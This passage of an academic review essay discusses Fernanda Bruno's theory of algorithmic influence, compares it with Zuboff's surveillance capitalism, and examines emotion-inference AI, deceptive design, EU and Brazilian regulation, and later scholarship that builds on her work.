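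The chapter doesn't offer a way to choose between networks of influence when people disagree. Many viewers like autoplay, for example. If Bruno does not want to appeal to individual autonomy, she needs another standard for deciding whose preference should be the default, and "collective care" is too vague to serve as one.

### Is prediction still necessary?

Bruno's work contains a tension over whether platforms still need prediction. In 2019, Bruno and colleagues wrote that, "from a certain perspective", companies that can monitor and intervene in real time no longer need to predict. In the 2022 chapter, Bruno treats prediction as central to algorithmic rationality and argues that without it there would be no hijacking of the future. Yet a few pages later, Bruno writes that the capture model has replaced the predictive one. This goes further than the 2019 article, which described the two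 as competing.

Most of the tension disappears if "prediction" here can mean forecasting either how people will rate something or what they will do. Developers stopped measuring success by how accurately they predicted star ratings, but their systems still have to forecast what people will watch, as the baking contest example showed. Hijacking the future only requires forecasting the next click or the next few minutes. Bruno does not draw this distinction herself, but the 2019 article comes close by describing capture as a kind of acceleration of the predictive model.

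Varian's point about selection bias helps to explain why companies that want to capture attention still have to predict how people will respond to a change. Past data may show that most people who finish one episode soon start another, but not how many more would do so if the next one started automatically. The most reliable way to predict that is to run an experiment.

Autoplay best supports the 2019 claim, because once a company has found that it works on average, the company can give it to everyone without forecasting anything about a particular viewer. But the 2019 article was about recommenders, which do need such forecasts, so the 2022 chapter's emphasis on prediction is closer to how they work.

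### Bruno and Zuboff

The return to prediction also brings Bruno closer to Zuboff. The chapter cites Zuboff only to support its points about the market in future behaviour, the concentration of knowledge and the Facebook cases, and Bruno states no disagreement with her. In 2019, Bruno and her co-authors said they preferred the term "data capitalism", but added that it was in dialogue with Zuboff's term. The other differences below are inferences from what the two have written.

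| Point | Zuboff | Bruno | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Human experience, which companies claim for free | Human experience, from which companies manufacture data | Difference of emphasis, inferred |
| Prediction | Companies sell forecasts in "behavioural futures markets" | Forecasts also narrow what people can do next | Agreement stated by Bruno |
| Automation of behaviour | The goal is to automate people themselves | Companies make some actions more likely | Agreement stated in 2019; later difference inferred |
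| Colonial history | A comparison with the Spanish conquest | A history that continues, with unequal effects | Inferred |
| The subject | An individual with a will to defend | A product of relations with people and machines | Inferred |
| Remedies | New laws and collective action | Regulation and technology outside the large companies | Inferred |

The first difference between Bruno and Zuboff is smaller than it looks. Zuboff's term "raw material" may suggest that data already exist and only need to be collected, which Bruno denies, but Zuboff also writes at length about how companies turn experience into data. On automation, the 2019 article repeats Zuboff's warning that companies want to automate our behaviour as well as the flow of information about us. In 2022 Bruno is mostly more cautious, writing that algorithms "subtly recommend" a direction and raise the probability that people will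 take it. This fits the small effects in the experiments better than automation does.

Zuboff and Bruno both compare data extraction with colonialism. Zuboff uses the comparison mainly as an analogy, likening the way technology companies simply declare their right to people's experience to the *Requerimiento* of 1513, a declaration that Spanish conquerors had to read to indigenous people before attacking them. Bruno, drawing on Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, argues that data extraction renews colonial practices and that large companies now treat the Global South as a source of cheap and plentiful data. She admits that the connection is complex and needs more research.

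Her best example, from the CGI.br seminar, is a partnership the Brazilian government announced in October 2020. Microsoft would provide AI for the National Employment System, which matches job seekers with vacancies. Bruno called the government's attitude "extremely colonial", because the system's data give a detailed view of a huge labour market and could inform future business as well as public policy. The example complicates the comparison with conquest, since Brazil's own government invited the company in.

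Zuboff and Bruno probably differ most in how they understand the subject. Zuboff defends what she calls the right to the future tense, a person's ability to imagine a future, intend it and promise to bring it about. This sounds a lot like Bruno's concern about the hijacking of the future, but Zuboff sees the threat as one to an individual will. Bruno's criticism of people who appeal to an autonomous subject could easily apply to Zuboff, although Bruno does not name her there. Zuboff could reply that she does not need a subject free of all influence, only one whose intentions companies do not secretly shape for profit.

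Bruno and Zuboff also seem to disagree about capitalism. Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism a "rogue mutation" of capitalism, which suggests that a healthier form is at least possible. Bruno presents the platforms as continuous with neoliberalism and colonial extraction, which leaves less of a healthy earlier form to return to.

Even so, Bruno would probably accept most of Zuboff's position on remedies. Zuboff thinks that existing privacy and competition law is not enough, has called for a ban on markets in human futures, and wants people to act collectively. But a ban would only stop companies from doing certain things, and Bruno also wants people to build their own platforms.

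## 2024 to 2026: emotion-inferring AI, regulation and scholarly responses

In December 2024, two years after the chapter, Bruno and Faltay published *IA emocional e design capcioso* in the journal *Liinc em Revista* with Alice Lerner and Helena Strecker of UFRJ. The article calls for a moratorium or ban on software that claims to detect people's emotions. It covers emotion inference, the automated attribution of emotional states from faces, voices, bodily signals or online behaviour, and deceptive design (*design capcioso*), which leads users to act against their intentions or without reflection.

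Bruno and her colleagues discuss both as problems of sovereignty. In scholarship, "digital sovereignty" usually means a state's control over its technology and data, but they ask what it could mean for a person. They know the word is awkward. Their article opens with Freud's remark that the ego is not master in its own house, so they cannot simply demand that companies give people back full control of themselves.

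### From clicks to faces and voices

MediaLab.UFRJ has studied these technologies since 2018 and published a timeline of cases in 2024. Bruno and colleagues use it to describe a change in what companies collect. The first generation of systems relied on online behaviour, such as posts, likes, purchases, mouse movements and typing speed. Newer ones also analyse facial expressions, eye movements, posture, the tone and pace of the voice, heartbeat and the electrical activity of the sweat glands in the palms. (The last of these is also one of the measurements in a lie detector.)

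People have less control over their bodies than over their clicks. Someone who does not want Facebook to know that a post made her angry can avoid clicking the Angry icon, but she can't do much about a twitch at the corner of her mouth. Bruno and colleagues argue that when companies treat involuntary signals as evidence, people lose the chance to negotiate or contest how others define them.

They link the change to the history of AI. For decades, most researchers tried to program machines with symbols and explicit rules. The rival "connectionist" approach, which now dominates, uses neural networks that learn from examples and so need enormous amounts of varied data. Platform companies had this data, and the networks' success gave them a reason to collect more, including data on emotions.

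As a collection of cases, the timeline shows what companies have tried to do but not how common each practice is. The idea of reading bodies is older than the Like button. Rovira Martorell and Tirado (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y pulsión*, trace it to Rosalind Picard, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who set out the field of "affective computing" in 1997. Picard thought inner emotional states were hard to isolate, partly because people's reports of them vary so much. She proposed that computers instead read outward signs, including words, tone of voice, facial expressions and physiological measurements. Because these signs also vary between people, she wanted computers to record the surroundings too.

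### The case against emotion inference

Many commercial systems that infer emotions from faces make less use of context. They are based on the work of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who studied the Fore people of Papua New Guinea because they had had little contact with the West. He reasoned that if the Fore recognised the same expressions as Americans, emotional expression might be universal. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen reported in 1971 that it was. Ekman listed six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) and later added contempt. He and Friesen also developed a system for coding every visible facial movement.

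Bruno and colleagues point out that Ekman knew little of the Fore language or culture, and that other researchers disputed his claim of universality at the time. Drawing on the media scholars Andrew McStay and Kate Crawford, they argue that engineers adopted his model because it suited their machines. A short list of emotions, each with its own expression, gives software a fixed set of labels to learn, and a company can sell the same product in every country. Bruno made the same argument about the Big Five in 2019.

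That explains why the model spread but does not show that it is wrong. To argue that, Bruno and colleagues rely mainly on the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led a large review of the evidence in 2019. According to them, she concluded that there is no evidence that people or machines can detect emotions from patterns of facial movement. Software that detects a frown has not necessarily detected anger.

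Barrett's review was a little more moderate than this. She and her co-authors found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably, and that they also scowl for other reasons. A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a camera records 1,000 moments in job interviews and the candidates are angry in 50 of them. They scowl in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the others.

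| | Moments | Scowls |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 50 | 15 |
| Not angry | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 |

Only 15 of the 110 scowls, about 14%, come from an angry candidate. An employer who rejected everyone who scowled, assuming they were angry, would be wrong about six times out of seven. But anger is nearly three times as common among the scowls as among all the moments, where it is 5%. A signal too unreliable for judging one person could still be worth money to an advertiser, as with the weak correlations in the Facebook personality research.

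Errors are also more common for some groups than others. In 2018, Lauren Rhue tested emotion software from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of professional basketball players. Bruno and colleagues cite her finding that such software tends to attribute more negative emotions, such as anger and contempt, to Black people. They place this in a longer history of reading character from the body that includes phrenology and criminal anthropometry, which helped justify racial hierarchies. Rhue's results apply only to two products from 2018, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the emotion features from its face-analysis service, but her test still shows that a system can be biased as well as inaccurate.

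The authors worry most about decisions on hiring, dismissal and school performance. A rejected candidate may never learn that software classed her as contemptuous, and would find it hard to prove that she was not. These cases support the authors' 2019 point about errors better than the Facebook cases did, because an employer can act directly on a single wrong label.

### Deceptive design

Deceptive design influences what people do rather than inferring what they feel. The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that websites and apps use to get people to buy or subscribe without thinking. He now calls them "deceptive patterns" and lists 16 types. They include false urgency, such as a countdown with no real deadline, and "confirmshaming", in which the button for refusing an offer reads something like "No thanks, I prefer to pay more".

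Bruno and colleagues' main example is an Uber update from May 2023. Previously, a passenger who had requested a ride could see the cancel button straight away. After the update, she had to open the trip information and give a reason before she could cancel. This applied even if no driver had accepted the ride, so the company could not justify it as protecting drivers from wasted journeys. Brignull calls this type of design "hard to cancel".

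Bruno and colleagues do not say how many passengers gave up, and the extra steps may have prevented some accidental cancellations. The design is also an odd example of what they call the *drible da consciência*, a football metaphor for dribbling past people's awareness. A passenger who has to search for a button and explain herself is probably more aware of what she is doing. Uber obstructed her intention, which counts as deceptive design under Bruno and colleagues' definition, but it did not need to bypass her awareness or know how she felt.

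The article suggests that the next stage will be harder to see. It cites the legal scholar Mark Leiser, who argues that deception is moving from the surface of websites into the architecture of systems. Anyone can take a screenshot of a hidden button, but if an app continually adjusts its offers to each user's mood, two users may never see the same screen, and neither can tell what the company changed. Such an app would combine emotion inference with modulation, as Bruno's concept implies. The article describes this mostly as something that AI companies promise, and gives no measured case.

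Bruno and colleagues cite research by Anthony Nadler and Lee McGuigan on digital marketing agencies. The agencies tell regulators that people are rational and knowingly exchange their data for relevant offers, but they sell their clients techniques that treat people as predictably irrational. This is good evidence for the double standard that Bruno described in 2022, because the same companies describe the same people differently to two audiences.

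### A ban, and the law's picture of the user

Bruno and colleagues conclude that no legal safeguard could give people enough protection from, or control over, systems that infer their emotions. They want the moratorium or ban to cover work, education, security and every other use by technology companies.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk, so companies may sell it if they meet certain requirements. Bruno and colleagues object that the safety exception leaves room for uses such as predictive policing. But police do not need the exception to use emotion recognition on suspects, because the prohibition covers only work and education.

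They also repeat a criticism that the digital rights organisation Access Now made in 2022 of a draft of the Act. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and Access Now read this as covering only data that can identify a person. A company could then claim that a device for measuring sweaty palms fell outside the rules, because sweaty palms don't identify anyone. However, lawmakers dropped the identification requirement from the final definition of biometric data.

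More important for Bruno's argument, the Act does not treat software that guesses moods from the content of posts, likes or reaction icons as emotion recognition, because such software does not use biometric data. The prohibition is aimed at the analysis of faces and voices, which her 2024 article discusses, and so does not cover most of the practices she described in 2019.

Article 5 also prohibits companies from using AI for subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or to exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only when the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Getting a passenger to give up on cancelling a cheap ride would be unlikely to meet that threshold, although the EU's Digital Services Act separately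 restricts deceptive interfaces on online platforms.

These rules illustrate Bruno and colleagues' warning that lawmakers may assume either a fully autonomous person, whom the law must keep free of influence, or a permanently vulnerable one, whom it must protect. Both assumptions treat people's desires and weaknesses as fixed attributes that a company can exploit or a regulator can defend, which conflicts with the view of the subject in Bruno's 2022 chapter. Bruno and colleagues want people to have a continuing say in the rules and settings of the systems they use, including a right to disagree and to reopen decisions.

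The criticism is a useful warning, but lawmakers can protect people without believing in either extreme, just as a speed limit does not assume that all drivers are reckless. A ban on emotion inference doesn't depend much on a theory of the user, because it applies to what the software does. Rules on deceptive design are harder to write, since somebody has to decide which influences are unacceptable. That may be why the paper is definite about the ban and vague about interfaces.

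In Brazil, the main proposal is bill 2338/2023. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, criticised it in August 2023 for allowing emotion recognition as long as companies told people about it. The coalition wanted the practice banned, arguing that facial expressions alone provide no scientific basis for identifying emotions and that emotion recognition violates people's privacy. The Senate approved an amended bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it.

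The Brazilian debate also covers virtual assistants. Bentes, who co-wrote the 2019 article, examines their regulation in relation to mental health in *Assistentes Virtuais Inteligentes e saúde mental* (Bentes, Sanches and Fonseca, 2024). These assistants raise a problem that clicks and faces don't, because users can describe their emotions directly. If someone tells a chatbot that she has been lying awake worrying about money, the company has much less to infer. Bruno's definition of the psychic economy of algorithms easily covers such disclosures, although she built her argument around feeds, faces and interfaces.

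### Scholars who build on Bruno

Direct criticism of Bruno's concept is scarce. Some scholars use it to support their own arguments, while others ask similar questions without citing her.

Rovira Martorell and Tirado, social psychologists at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, cite the 2019 article to argue that companies refine their profiles of users through constant small experiments, and that data about emotion and personality feed these profiles. They also draw on Bentes, whose 2022 doctoral thesis uses "technobehaviourism" for the combination of psychological techniques with AI's statistical power.

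They ask how companies build this power into the design of an app, and they think it takes two technologies. Affective computing turns emotions into data. A company also has to get people to come back, and it can use the "hook model" from Nir Eyal's *Hooked* to do this. The model has four stages: a trigger, an action, a variable reward and an investment.

Rovira Martorell and Tirado apply this to BeReal, a photo-sharing app they studied in 2023. BeReal notifies users at an unpredictable time each day and gives them two minutes to take a picture. The notification is the trigger, and taking the picture is the action. Users can then see their friends' posts, which may be funny or dull, so the reward varies. The picture is also an investment, because it gives users a reason to return for their friends' reactions and gives those friends something to look at.

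The authors conclude that the app creates habits and circulates emotions, which lets the company link them to particular situations and build behavioural profiles. They call this a "pulsional" (drive-based) apparatus because it sets off actions without conscious reflection, and they consider it harmful to freedom. Ethnography is a good way to study the first part of this argument, since researchers can watch people respond to a notification. It is a less direct way to study profiling, which happens on the company's computers.

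They also write that Facebook's researchers spread emotions by showing users more positive or negative content, when the researchers had only removed posts. They cite the *myPersonality* research for the claim that Facebook activity predicts personality, without mentioning how large its errors were for individuals. The article therefore applies Bruno's argument to a new setting but adds little new evidence of influence. Tirado and Rovira have since written a chapter with Tiziano Picardo de Castro about emotions on TikTok, in *Oficinando em Rede* (Maurente and Cardoso, 2026).

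### Why do people take part?

*A economia libidinal da governança algorítmica*, an article in *Psicologia USP*, offers a psychoanalytic account of what people want from an app. Hooks and habits explain only how people return to it. The article runs parallel to Bruno's work rather than responding to it. It cites nothing by her, although it does cite another article from the 2019 issue of *Revista Famecos* in which hers appeared.

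The article takes its main ideas from Freud and the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. For Lacan, desire comes from a lack that no object can fill, so getting what we wanted does not end the wanting. A drive, by contrast, is satisfied by repeating its own movement. On this view, someone who scrolls for an hour without finding anything good may still get satisfaction from the scrolling itself.

The article then links four demands that platforms make on users to four drives in Lacan's theory. The demand to express oneself corresponds to the oral drive, and the demand to accumulate things, such as followers, to the anal drive. The demand to be visible corresponds to the scopic drive, which concerns looking and being looked at, and the demand to conform to norms corresponds to the invocatory drive, which concerns the voice.

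This account adds to the work of Bruno, who explains how companies influence people at the edges of their awareness but says less about why people enjoy it. It also fits her 2024 article, which starts from Freud. But the account is hard to test. It is theoretical and based on existing literature, and it is not obvious what observation would show that collecting followers has nothing to do with the anal drive. In many cases, wanting friends, status or customers may explain the behaviour just as well.

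### Are users passive victims?

Another line of criticism, called "platform pragmatics", starts from those ordinary motives. Its proponents argue that theories of surveillance and algorithmic control too often treat users as passive victims. They criticise Zuboff and the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, among others, but not Bruno. For example, a delivery courier might film her shifts while she waits for orders, study which clips do well, copy a popular format and earn a little from the views. The algorithm influences what she makes without fully controlling her, and she uses the platform to supplement a poor wage.

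If this objection applied to Bruno, she could accept much of it. Bruno and colleagues reject the permanently vulnerable subject as firmly as the autonomous one, and they write that people both produce and are produced by the relations they live in. They could add that the courier's skill does not give her as much power as the company. The company can change its ranking overnight without asking her, and the format she spent months learning may stop working.

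They sometimes suggest the opposite, saying that emotion inference leaves no room for any autonomy and borrowing descriptions of users as objects or prey. Their argument for a ban does not require such strong claims. A worker who learns to keep a pleasant face in front of an emotion-reading camera still has some agency, even if she should not have to use it that way.
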